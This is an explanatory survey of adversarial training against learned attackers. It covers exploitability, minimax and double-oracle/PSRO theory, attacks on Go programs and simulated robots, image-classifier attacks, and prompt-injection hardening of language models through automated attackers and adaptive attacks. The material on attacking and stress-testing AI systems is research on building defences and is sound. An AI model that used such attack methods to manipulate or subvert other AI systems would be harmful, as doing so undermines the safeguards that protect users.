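# Adversarial training against learned attackers and the persistence of new exploits

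## Learned attackers, retraining, and what would count as robustness

Developers use adversarial training to make a machine-learning system more reliable by training it on situations that an opponent has chosen to make it fail. The opponent can be a person, a fixed list of known tricks, or a second program that learns by practice to beat the first. With a learned opponent, developers train the first program on its losses, let the second practise again, and repeat. Researchers have run this loop on programs that play Go, on simulated robots, and on language models that read email and browse the web for a user.

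A system hardened by adversarial training usually stops losing to the opponents it trained against. People dispute whether it has become hard to beat in general or has only learned to handle those opponents. The difference matters most when outsiders can look for weaknesses after release.

### Victim and attacker

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number the agent receives as feedback on how well its actions serve the task. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines reinforcement learning as learning a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

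The set-up is a game between two agents. The victim is the agent that somebody wants to harden, and the attacker (also called the "adversary") is trained by reinforcement learning to make the victim fail. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) used this set-up with simulated robots, in games such as a soccer penalty shootout between two humanoids. The victims had trained against old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, but attackers still learned policies that reliably made them fail.

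An attacker can target a victim without being its opponent in a game. In some robotics work, the attacker slightly alters the victim's sensor readings. Against a language-model agent, it may write prompt injections, which are text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

Results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "white-box" for full knowledge of a model, including its weights, and "black-box" for an attacker who can only send inputs and observe outputs, with or without the model's numerical scores. In the Go experiments of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can query the victim's network on any input but cannot read the weights. This is close to what Nasr, Carlini and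 colleagues call black-box access with scores.

### Best response and exploitability

Write v(π, α) for the victim's average result when the victim plays policy π and the attacker plays policy α. The best response to π is the attacker policy that makes this result as bad as possible for the victim:

b(π) = the α that minimises v(π, α)

An optimal victim picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. The result it can guarantee in this way is the value of the game, v*. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a solution exists for two-player zero-sum games of finite length, chess and Go among them. Exploitability is how far a given victim falls short of that guarantee when it meets its best response:

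exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define exploitability this way in *Approximate Exploitability*, then average it over the two player positions because moving first may be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0, because nobody can beat a random player on average. A victim that always plays rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the maximum. A victim that picks at random has exploitability 0.

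Computing b(π) exactly requires going through the whole tree of possible games, so nobody can do it for a game the size of Go. Attackers can instead be trained to estimate it by freezing the victim's policy. The victim then becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the search for a best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one learner. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers this way against a learned agent in two games small enough to compute the exact value. The attackers recovered about 93% of that value in Leduc poker and about 97% in Liar's Dice.

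The attacker that comes out is still an approximation. Since b(π) is by definition the worst opponent the victim could meet, any other attacker α does at most as much damage, and so

v* − v(π, α) ≤ exploitability(π)

Any attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. If the attacker loses, the victim may be strong or the search may have been poor. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method learned to beat a program that had trained for 50,000 steps but found no way to beat the same program at 100,000 steps or more. They attributed this to the attacker never getting a first win to learn from, and did not conclude that the later version was safe.

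More recent work tries to make the search for attackers more reliable. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, freeze the finished policy, train ten attackers against it from each seat, and keep the most damaging one. They still call the result a lower bound, comparable only with figures obtained on the same search budget. Ten attackers may be too few, because the best way to train an attacker can depend on the defence. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found with simulated robots that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one defence often produce a weak one against another, so a defence can look robust merely because nobody tuned the attackers to it. They considered 2,328 learned attackers per agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

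Ordinary matches are no substitute for testing with a learned attacker. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues set a nearly optimal player against a weak agent, and it won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. A near-optimal player protects itself but does not seek out its opponent's mistakes. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compared two programs for a digital card game that were almost exactly even head to head. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of one program won 90.1% of games, while an attacker trained the same way against the other won 61.9%. The second program had access to its opponent's deck list in the attack runs but not in the head-to-head games, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, though the 28-point gap is large.

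### The training loop

Iterated adversarial training puts the search for attackers inside the training of the victim. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of it on KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, and their version shows the mechanics well:

1. Freeze the victim.
2. Train an attacker on games against the frozen victim, learning only from the attacker's own moves. Stop when it wins most games or the computing budget runs out.
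3. Freeze the attacker.
4. Retrain the victim on a mix of games, 18% against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate levels off.
5. Go back to the first step with the new victim, and start the next attacker from the last one.

The ordinary games in step 4 are meant to preserve general skill. A victim trained only against the attacker could learn to beat that one unusual opponent but lose general Go skill. A higher share of attacked games would presumably harden the victim faster but weaken its normal play somewhat.

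Other versions train the attacker and defenders at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against a varied set of language models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original task. It then used the trained attacker to generate prompt injections for training a separate model, GPT-5.6.

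A loop like this need not end in a robust victim, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If the victim starts by playing rock, the attacker learns paper, the victim retrains and learns scissors, the next attacker learns rock, and the victim switches to paper. Each retrained victim beats the attacker it just trained against, but its exploitability is still 1, the same as at the start.

Some training loops avoid this cycle. In fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones, and the exploitability of that average falls to zero over successive rounds. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that convergence can be slow and that every round requires solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem. The guarantee also depends on true best responses, which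 nobody has in a large game.

Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, an optimal Go player has no need to randomise, because both players see the whole board. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining therefore need not cycle through the same strategies. Tseng and colleagues also kept games from all earlier rounds in the victim's training data, which guards against forgetting old attackers. But neither fact limits how many different attacks remain to be found.

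### Known, tuned and fresh attackers

When the last round ends, the developer wants to measure how robust the finished victim is, and the result depends heavily on which opponents the victim plays.

Known attackers, which the victim has already trained against, take the least effort to test against. Beating them shows that the retraining worked against those attackers, but little else. Retraining changed the victim's policy from π to π′. The known attacker learned to beat π, so there is no reason to expect it to be close to b(π′). Its failure against π′ is compatible with any level of exploitability.

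A developer can also let a known attacker resume training against the victim once the victim's own training is finished. This takes relatively little compute, since the attacker starts from a strategy that used to work and may need only a small change. If a little tuning is enough for the attacker to win again, the victim had learned to recognise the original form of the attack without correcting the mistake it exploited.

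A fresh attacker trains against the frozen victim after hardening has ended, and reuses nothing from the attackers used during hardening. It can find a different kind of weakness. Fresh attackers rarely start from random weights, because that would take a lot of compute. Tseng and colleagues started one of theirs from an early, half-trained network that had not yet learned the attack the hardening was meant to stop.

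Only attackers tuned or newly trained against the policy the developer will release can measure its robustness, because only they search for a best response to it. An outside attacker will also have access to the finished system and time to adapt. Security researchers call an attack tuned to a particular defence, by training or by search, an adaptive attack, and Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation of a defence is not convincing without strong adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences that score well on fixed lists of prompt injections and found that adaptive attacks succeeded against some of them up to 50% of the time. Hardened Go programs similarly beat the attackers they had trained against but lost to newly trained ones.

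The lower-bound problem applies here too. A win by a newly trained attacker shows that the victim is still exploitable, but a loss is only as informative as the effort put into the attack. A claim of robustness therefore needs to come with the number of attackers, their starting points and the computing power they used.

### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability is exact but crude as a measure for a game like chess. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so they have the same exploitability, though no one would call them equally good. Tseng and colleagues propose three other definitions, which capture different things a user might care about.

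A victim is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunder that a competent human would avoid. Formally, it fails if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better outcome. The observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person does not have to be the better player overall. The cyclic attack, for example, is a Go strategy that wins by capturing a ring-shaped group that the program wrongly treats as safe. The attacker keeps a small group of its own inside the ring. An amateur who took over in time would capture that small group, so a program that fails to do so is not human-robust, even if it can beat champions.

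Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while taking no longer per move than the victim. Suppose a victim took 1,000 GPU-days to train, and someone trains an attacker in 50 GPU-days that beats it in three games out of four. The victim's robustness at that win rate is then at most 5% of its own training compute, and it may be lower, since a better method might need even less. Robustness also depends heavily on the attacker's access to the victim. With white-box access, an attacker can copy the victim and win half its games without any training.

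Go programs search ahead before each move, and the positions they examine are counted as visits. A victim has inference-compute robustness against an attacker if its win rate rises quickly as it is given more visits. Tseng and colleagues compare this increase with how quickly the victim's win rate rises against a copy of itself held to a fixed number of visits. If the victim needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, it has a weakness that more search does not easily fix. One of their new attackers won most games against a victim with a modest search budget but almost none once the victim had several thousand visits, so the victim is robust to that attacker by this measure.

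More search does not always make a program harder to exploit. In Rubin's card game, adding search made the program much harder to exploit than a rival that played without any. But a version that considered 64 possible hidden hands and decks lost 69.3% of games against its trained attacker, compared with 61.9% for a version that considered 16.

A victim can also satisfy one definition of robustness and fail the others, so whether the loop produces robustness depends on the definition. People give three broad answers. The first is that it works. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, although GPT-Red is by then a known attacker. The second is that it only patches known attacks. Tseng and colleagues' results seem to fit this view, since new variants of an old attack still get through after repeated rounds of repair. The third is that it gives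 defenders more time. OpenAI comes close to this view when it writes about its browser agent, describing a continuous hunt for new attacks and saying it expects to work on prompt injection for years.

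## The view that training against a learned attacker produces real robustness

People who think training against a learned attacker produces real robustness can point to successful experiments and to a mathematical argument that covers attackers the victim did not encounter in training.

### The minimax argument

Let π* be an optimal victim policy, one that guarantees the value of the game, v*. Then by definition

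v(π*, α) ≥ v* for every attacker policy α

This guarantee covers attackers that nobody has trained yet. Even a new attacker with unlimited computing power can hold π* to v* but no lower, so π* has exploitability 0 and no exploit is left to find. Similarly, a policy with exploitability 0.05 falls at most 0.05 short of v* on average against any attacker.

Adversarial training aims at π* by solving

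max over π of min over α of v(π, α)

The attacker's training does the inner minimisation and the victim's training does the outer maximisation. In a zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, swapping their order doesn't change the value. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. If training reaches this equilibrium, the victim's robustness doesn't depend on which attacks it saw during training.

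The conclusion follows deductively from its assumptions, so critics have to dispute them. The training loop may never get near the equilibrium, or a real attacker may have options that the training game didn't include.

### Disturbance forces as the attacker's moves

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied this argument to simulated robots. Pinto and colleagues wanted policies that would still work when the world differed from the simulator, for example when a robot trained to walk on carpet has to walk on ice. Because nobody can list all such differences in advance, they treated them as extra forces on the robot's body. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. An attacker that chooses the forces can then stand in for whatever the simulator gets wrong.

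At every time step, the victim and the attacker both observe the state of the body. The victim then moves its joints, and the attacker pushes on fixed points on the body. The game is zero-sum, which gives the minimax objective above, with v as the victim's total reward over an episode. Because training for good average performance could produce a policy that fails badly in a few conditions, Pinto and colleagues aimed to improve the worst few per cent of outcomes. The attacker seeks out these outcomes because they give it the most reward. A cap on the attacker's force limits how bad they can get. With a cap of zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, while an attacker with no reasonable cap can always stop the victim.

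The two sides train in turns, each against a frozen version of the other, until the policies converge. Pinto and colleagues kept the attacker learning because a victim that faces a fixed attacker could overfit to that attacker's actions.

They tried the method on five simulated bodies and compared it with the same learning algorithm without an attacker. The rewards below are for each method's best policy, with no attacker present.

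| Body | Where the attacker pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (a single leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D (a two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

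Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On all four of the harder bodies, the average policy was better when trained with an attacker than without one. Adversarial training raised the best reward by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D, and lowered it by about 1% or less on Swimmer and Hopper. So it did little harm to the robots' ordinary skill, and often improved it.

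Robustness was tested by freezing the finished policies and training a new attacker against them. Policies that had been trained against an attacker earned more reward in this test than those trained without one. This is close to a test with a fresh attacker, although the new attackers pushed on the same points of the body as the attackers used in training.

Pinto and colleagues also tested the policies under changed physics. All policies had trained with standard friction and a standard mass (6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2D, in the simulator's units). As the mass of the torso or pendulum moved away from its training value, the hardened policies kept significantly more of their reward than the ordinary policies did. When friction changed, the ordinary policies' reward fell sharply and the hardened policies' reward fell less. When both changed at once, on Hopper and HalfCheetah,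 the hardened policies did better at most combinations.

These results are good evidence against the idea that the loop only patches known attacks. No policy had trained with a different mass or friction, yet the benefit of training against pushes carried over to both. But a heavier torso is not chosen to exploit the victim's weak points, so the physics tests are weaker evidence of robustness to opponents that search for those points.

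The attackers targeted weak points. When the cart stood still and the pole was already leaning, the attacker pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. Pushing the other way would have worked less well, because the cart could have slowed down.

### Why the attack must keep adapting

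Research on image classifiers shows that training can go wrong when the attack it uses is too simple. A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. The fast gradient sign method makes such changes with little computation, by shifting every pixel in a single step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a classifier trained on images altered this way. It correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images, but between 86% and 89% of images altered by the same method.

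A classifier trained against a one-step attack can even score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change can reveal the label, an effect called "label leaking". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) attributes this to overfitting, because the one-step method produces only a narrow range of altered images. Testing such a classifier with the training attack would therefore overstate its robustness.

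Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a stronger attack inside the training loop. They wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average over images (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the network's error. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most a small amount. They searched for the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps to increase the error and moves back inside S whenever a step leaves it. Training repeats this search against the current network, so the attack adapts as the network changes.

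The search could get stuck on weak attacks and miss a much stronger one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The runs produced many different altered images, but the network's error values on them clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on the network's gradients would do much better, so a network that resists this attack should resist the others too.

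Their best networks labelled an impressive 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% of small colour photographs. They also found that resisting attacks takes a much larger network than labelling clean images does. The guarantee covers only the changes in S, not larger changes or changes of another kind.

Once a learned attacker stops learning, the victim can find a simple defense against the attacks it tends to produce, just as it can with the one-step method.

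### Rock-paper-scissors with a pool of attackers

Even an attacker that keeps adapting does not guarantee robustness, because a victim that retrains only on the newest attacker can cycle through the same strategies forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Keeping the old attackers breaks the cycle. Wins again count as +1 and losses as −1. The victim starts with rock, and the first attacker plays paper. The victim switches to scissors, and the second attacker plays rock. The victim now trains against a pool of both attackers and looks for the mix of moves with the best worst-case result against them.

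The victim has no reason to play rock, because paper does better against both attackers. If it plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, it averages p − s against the rock attacker and s against the paper attacker. The lower of these averages is highest when they are equal, so p = 2s, which gives 2/3 paper and 1/3 scissors. The victim then averages +1/3 against either attacker.

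A new attacker that always plays scissors wins two-thirds of the time and ties the rest, so the victim averages −2/3. Once scissors joins the pool, the victim's best mix is one third of each move, which averages 0 against any attacker.

| Attackers in the pool | Victim's best policy | Worst result against the pool | Result against the best fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Scissors | +1 | −1 |
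| Paper, rock | 2/3 paper, 1/3 scissors | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Paper, rock, scissors | 1/3 of each | 0 | 0 |

As the pool grows, the victim's score against known attackers falls and its true worst-case score rises, until both equal the value of the game. A developer who tested only with known attackers would choose the victim in the top row, which is the most exploitable of the three.

### Double oracle and PSRO

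The example was easy because the victim could compare all its moves. In a large game neither side can list its policies, so both sides need a pool. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a method for this in 2003, called double oracle. Their running example was a robot planning a path while an opponent decides where to place sensors. The method works as follows:

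1. Start each side with one policy or a few.
2. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which each side may use only its own pool. This gives each side a mix of its policies.
3. Compute each side's best response to the other side's mix, searching through all possible policies.
4. Add the best responses to the pools and return to step 2.
5. Stop when neither best response improves on the current mix.

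The last step gives optimists what they want from a hardening method, which is robustness to attackers outside the training pool. If a true best response gains nothing against the victim's mix of strategies, then no other attacker can gain anything either.

Step 3 is impossible to do exactly in a large game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues replaced it with reinforcement learning in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each new policy trains against opponents drawn at random from the other side's mix. Simulated games between all the policies then fill in a table of results, which determines the next mix. A victim hardened this way can be a collection of networks, each with its own probability.

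Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in how they weight the old opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. With equilibrium weights, a policy trains only against equilibrium opponents and learns nothing about situations those opponents never bring about, so Lanctot and colleagues' own version gives every policy in the pool at least a small chance of being the opponent.

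Learned attackers are only approximate best responses. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), which uses PSRO to train robust agents, notes that convergence does not require exact best responses, only that new policies keep being added. But approximation makes the stopping test less reliable, because an attacker that fails to improve on the mix may just have been trained badly.

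### How many rounds it takes

Double oracle always finishes in a finite game, because each round adds a new policy and the number of policies is finite. In the worst case it has to add all of them, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. A large game has far too many policies to add them all.

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) presents small games in which double oracle reaches its worst case, or something close to it. In one, both players choose a number at the same time, and the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The optimal policy is to choose the highest number allowed. But the best response to an opponent whose highest number is 50 is 51, because winning by exactly one scores double. The highest number in the pools therefore rises by at most one per round. Players can enter their number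 in binary, so 20 yes-or-no choices are enough for about a million numbers. From a random start, double oracle then needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

Until the very end of this loop, a fresh attacker could beat the latest policy by the full 2 points. A developer watching the loop would still see steady progress, because each new policy beats all the earlier ones.

Zhang and Sandholm also describe a game in which one player picks a string of binary digits and the opponent tries to guess all of it. Reaching an exact equilibrium again takes exponentially many rounds, but the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, so a developer who can accept a small weakness can reach that level quickly. They also say that double oracle and its descendants usually need only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games too large to enumerate,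 and that researchers have applied them to the computer game StarCraft and to a version of the board game Stratego. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) likewise reports that double oracle often stops early.

These successes support the optimists, though a system can play well and still be exploitable. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new game will behave like the guessing game or like the bigger-number game, and each round requires training at least one more attacker.

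### Hardened agents against new opponents

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) directly tested this view in the video game Pong. The starting agent had trained for 45 million steps against the game's built-in opponent and learned a "kill shot" into the top or bottom of the court that this opponent could not return. The paper compared it with agents from two hardening schemes. In the first, a chain, each new agent trained against its frozen predecessor until it averaged more than 15 points over ten matches (a match goes to 21), then became the next agent's opponent. In the second, the agent played against a random pick from a pool of five recent versions of itself, with a new version added every 250,000 steps.

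He and colleagues then froze the finished agents, trained new opponents to beat them, and recorded the opponents' scores after 6 million steps. Against the starting agent, new opponents reached the maximum of 21 points within about 1 million steps. The hardened agents gave up fewer points, and within both schemes the later agents were consistently harder to beat than the earlier ones.

The chain did not cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, even though training against only the newest opponent made that possible. The first agent in the chain beat the starting agent by an average of 16.7 points, the fourth by 19.5 and the seventh by 20, so later agents could still beat a much earlier opponent. In Pong, getting better against one opponent seems to mean getting better in general.

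He and colleagues also looked for signs of this inside the networks. They tried to use a linear formula to predict where the ball would land from the activity in an agent's last layer. The formula explained 41% of the variation for the starting agent, 55% for the pool agent and 57% for the chain agent. The hardened agents seem to have learned more about the ball's path, in addition to how to respond to particular opponents.

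This is probably the best small-scale evidence for the optimists, because the test used new opponents and robustness rose with further training. But Pong is a simple game with few ways to play. An opponent trained for more than 6 million steps, or with a different learning algorithm, might also have scored higher.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an attacker that makes small changes to a robot's motor commands. In simulation, the robot was driving to a goal, and the attacker tried to steer it to a different place. The attacker did better without the robot's sensor readings, when its only inputs were the commands and the robot's distance from the attacker's target location.

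Lee and colleagues tried three ways of hardening the victim. Training both agents together from scratch failed, and so did training a new victim against an attacker that was already skilled. Only the third worked, in which a victim that could already drive well continued its training under attack. In the setting where the two goals could be closest together, hardening reduced the number of times the attacker reached its goal from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode. The victim reached its own goal 5.7 times under attack, up from about once. With no attacker present, its score fell from 11.5 to 9.4.

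Halving the attacks is a real gain, but the result is weaker evidence than the Pong test. The victim trained against a fixed attacker, and Lee and colleagues expected that an attacker would need retraining once the victim had changed much, so the 6.0 is best read as a score against a known attacker. Success also varied widely with the random starting point. The defence may also be hard to use in practice, because the robots that resisted best tended to push their motors to the limit in one direction or the other, which wears out real machinery.

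### When the training does not converge

The two failures Lee and colleagues describe are examples of a general problem with the loop. Alternating updates may not bring the victim to the equilibrium that the minimax argument assumes. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that Pinto and colleagues' scheme can break down even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest settings in control theory, where the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic.

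In their example the state is a single number x, and the victim tries to keep it near zero. Without any control, x grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step. The victim's policy is a number K and the attacker's is a number L, and together they give

next x = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) · x

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the victim starts at K = −4.6, which gives a factor of 0.63 when the attacker does nothing, so x shrinks quickly. If the victim then stays fixed while the attacker trains, L rises, and once it passes about 2.47 the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit. The victim's cost is then no longer a meaningful number, and training cannot continue. Yet an equilibrium exists at about K = −5.5 and L = 0.88, where the factor is 0.36, well within the stable range.

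A better starting point does not solve the problem. At K = −6.6, the victim can withstand even the worst attacker, which settles at L = −2.56. But if the victim then trains long enough against that one frozen attacker, its updates move it into the unstable region.

Zhang and colleagues also found a version that works. It trains the attacker to its best response, moves the victim by one small step, and repeats. They proved that if the victim starts from a policy that can already withstand the worst attacker, this method converges to the equilibrium and the victim stays robustly stable throughout. They offer a separate procedure from control theory for finding such a policy. The proof covers only linear systems, so it gives no guarantee for neural networks that control robots.

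Recent work still treats instability as a central difficulty. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a victim that must keep reacting to a changing attacker before its own policy has settled, which slows or prevents convergence. They steady the training by averaging several estimates of each action's value. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* points out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful attacker is easier than learning a stable controller, and that too strong an attacker can make the victim less robust.

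*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, shows this in a simulated walker. Under an unrestrained attacker, the walker spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving, so it learned little about walking. Wu and colleagues changed the attacker's reward to penalize it when the walker was already in a risky state, such as leaning or crouching too low. The attacker then eased off when the walker was in trouble and pushed hard when it was steady. The walker earned more reward, and its results varied less between runs, than with an attacker that ignored risk or one that pushed harder when the walker was in trouble.

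Some other methods restrain the attacker by increasing its strength gradually over training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) scores both sides on the ratio of harm done to force used, so that the attacker no longer benefits from brute force.

Restraining the attacker seems to produce better robots, but it weakens the argument that they are robust. The minimax guarantee requires a victim that has faced the attacker's best response, and these methods deliberately train the victim against a weaker attacker. Testing is then needed to find out whether the trained victim can withstand a full-strength one.

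Training can also stabilize without producing a robust controller. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) pitted controllers for groups of wind turbines against attackers that corrupt their sensor readings, and tested the controllers and attackers from every stage of training against each other. One of the training methods, self-play, levelled off, which would normally suggest convergence, but it did so with the attacker dominating the controller.

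### Bounded attacks and free opponents

Much of the best evidence for the optimists comes from experiments that limited the attacker's options. Pinto and colleagues' attackers chose two to six numbers at each time step, under a cap on force. Mądry and colleagues' attacker could change each pixel only slightly. In such settings, a victim that withstands the strongest attack will usually withstand weaker ones, and a thorough search can find attacks close to the worst case. The tight clustering of error values in Mądry and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence of the second point for images.

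An opponent in a game of Go, or a person writing a prompt injection, has much more freedom. Two strategies may have nothing in common, so learning to answer one may not help against the other. That may be why long practice against earlier opponents did not protect the humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*.

The minimax argument also applies to free opponents, as optimists can point out, since an optimal policy exists even for Go. But it doesn't establish how much training it takes to get close to that policy. Language is harder still, because nobody can list everything an attacker might try, so the developer has to choose which attacks the training game will include. With GPT-Red, OpenAI is betting that covering a wide range of attacks can make up for this.

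## The view that retraining repairs known exploits and leaves the weakness

Sceptics accept that a robust policy exists and that training against an attacker could in principle reach it, but they doubt that retraining comes close in practice. They argue that the victim learns to recognise the attacks it was shown but keeps the fault that made them possible, so the next attacker finds another way to exploit it.

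The training objective gives them a reason to think so. Suppose the victim retrains on a mix of games, a share q against a frozen attacker α₁ and the rest against a normal opponent β. It then maximises

q · v(π, α₁) + (1 − q) · v(π, β)

Reinforcement learning improves the victim's choices in the situations that come up in those games. A situation that neither α₁ nor β ever brings about adds nothing to the sum, so training does not directly correct a bad choice there. The choice may still change, because adjusting a neural network's response to one situation also shifts its responses to others, but this side effect can make the choice better or worse. A new attacker searches for situations where the victim still chooses badly, so its success depends heavily on how far corrections spread beyond the situations seen in training.

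### The humanoid robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran the first clear test in *Adversarial Policies*. Their defence experiment used a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner (the victim) tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker (the attacker) tries to stop it. The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

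The attacker learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position rather than block the runner, and the runner then fell over without any contact. The attacker won about 87% of episodes this way, while a normal blocker won 48%.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of episodes but lost 78% to the normal blocker. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing its opponent. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time.

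They then retrained the runner in two ways. In "single" training it faced only the frozen attacker. In "dual" training it faced either the attacker or a normal blocker, picked at random for each episode. Both methods cut the known attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%.

New attackers trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the original attacker had. They used a different trick, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so this weakness existed before the retraining and remained after it.

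New attackers could still beat the retrained runner, as sceptics predict, and hardened Go programs later showed the same pattern. But the new attackers had to make physical contact with the runner, while the first attacker did not. Gleave and colleagues concluded that retraining does seem to protect against attacks that merely confuse the victim. They thought a promising direction was to scale it up by continually adding new agents to a pool of opponents. Perhaps the runner had two separate weaknesses and retraining fixed one of them.

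The attackers' win rate cannot settle whether retraining repairs the underlying weakness, because it depends only on the worst weakness left. If a victim has ten weaknesses and each lets an attacker win 87% of the time, repairing nine of them leaves the best attacker's win rate at 87%. An unchanged win rate after one round of retraining could therefore mean that the weakness remains, or that retraining repaired it and the victim had others.

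Gleave and colleagues also suggest why long practice against earlier opponents had not protected the victims. Two policies that train against each other can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change even though a very different strategy would win. A new attacker starts from a random policy, probably far from that equilibrium, so it can find the winning strategy.

### How far a repair spreads

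Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, used the same humanoid games to compare victims retrained on different attackers. They built a stronger attacker that learns during training to predict the victim's next move. They tested it against victims retrained on a mix of a normal opponent and an attacker from one of several methods. The table gives the share of games each victim won against the stronger attacker.

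| Attacker used in retraining | Kick and Defend (penalty shootout) | You Shall Not Pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 33% |
| Gleave and colleagues' method | 31% | 46% |
| A later method | 52% | 58% |
| The stronger attacker's own method | 91% | 88% |

Retraining on the older attackers clearly helped against an attacker the victim had not faced, so the strict claim that a victim learns to resist only the attacks it was shown is wrong for these games. The gain was much smaller, though, than the gain from training on the stronger attacker itself. Bui and colleagues did not train fresh attackers against the retrained victims, so the 91% and 88% may be as misleading as the runner's success against its known attacker.

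### Loss of ordinary skill

Retraining can also make the victim worse against normal opponents. After single training, the humanoid runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Dual training largely prevented this, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against normal opponents but that an attacker can easily manipulate. If so, a victim that stops using those cues will play somewhat worse in normal games.

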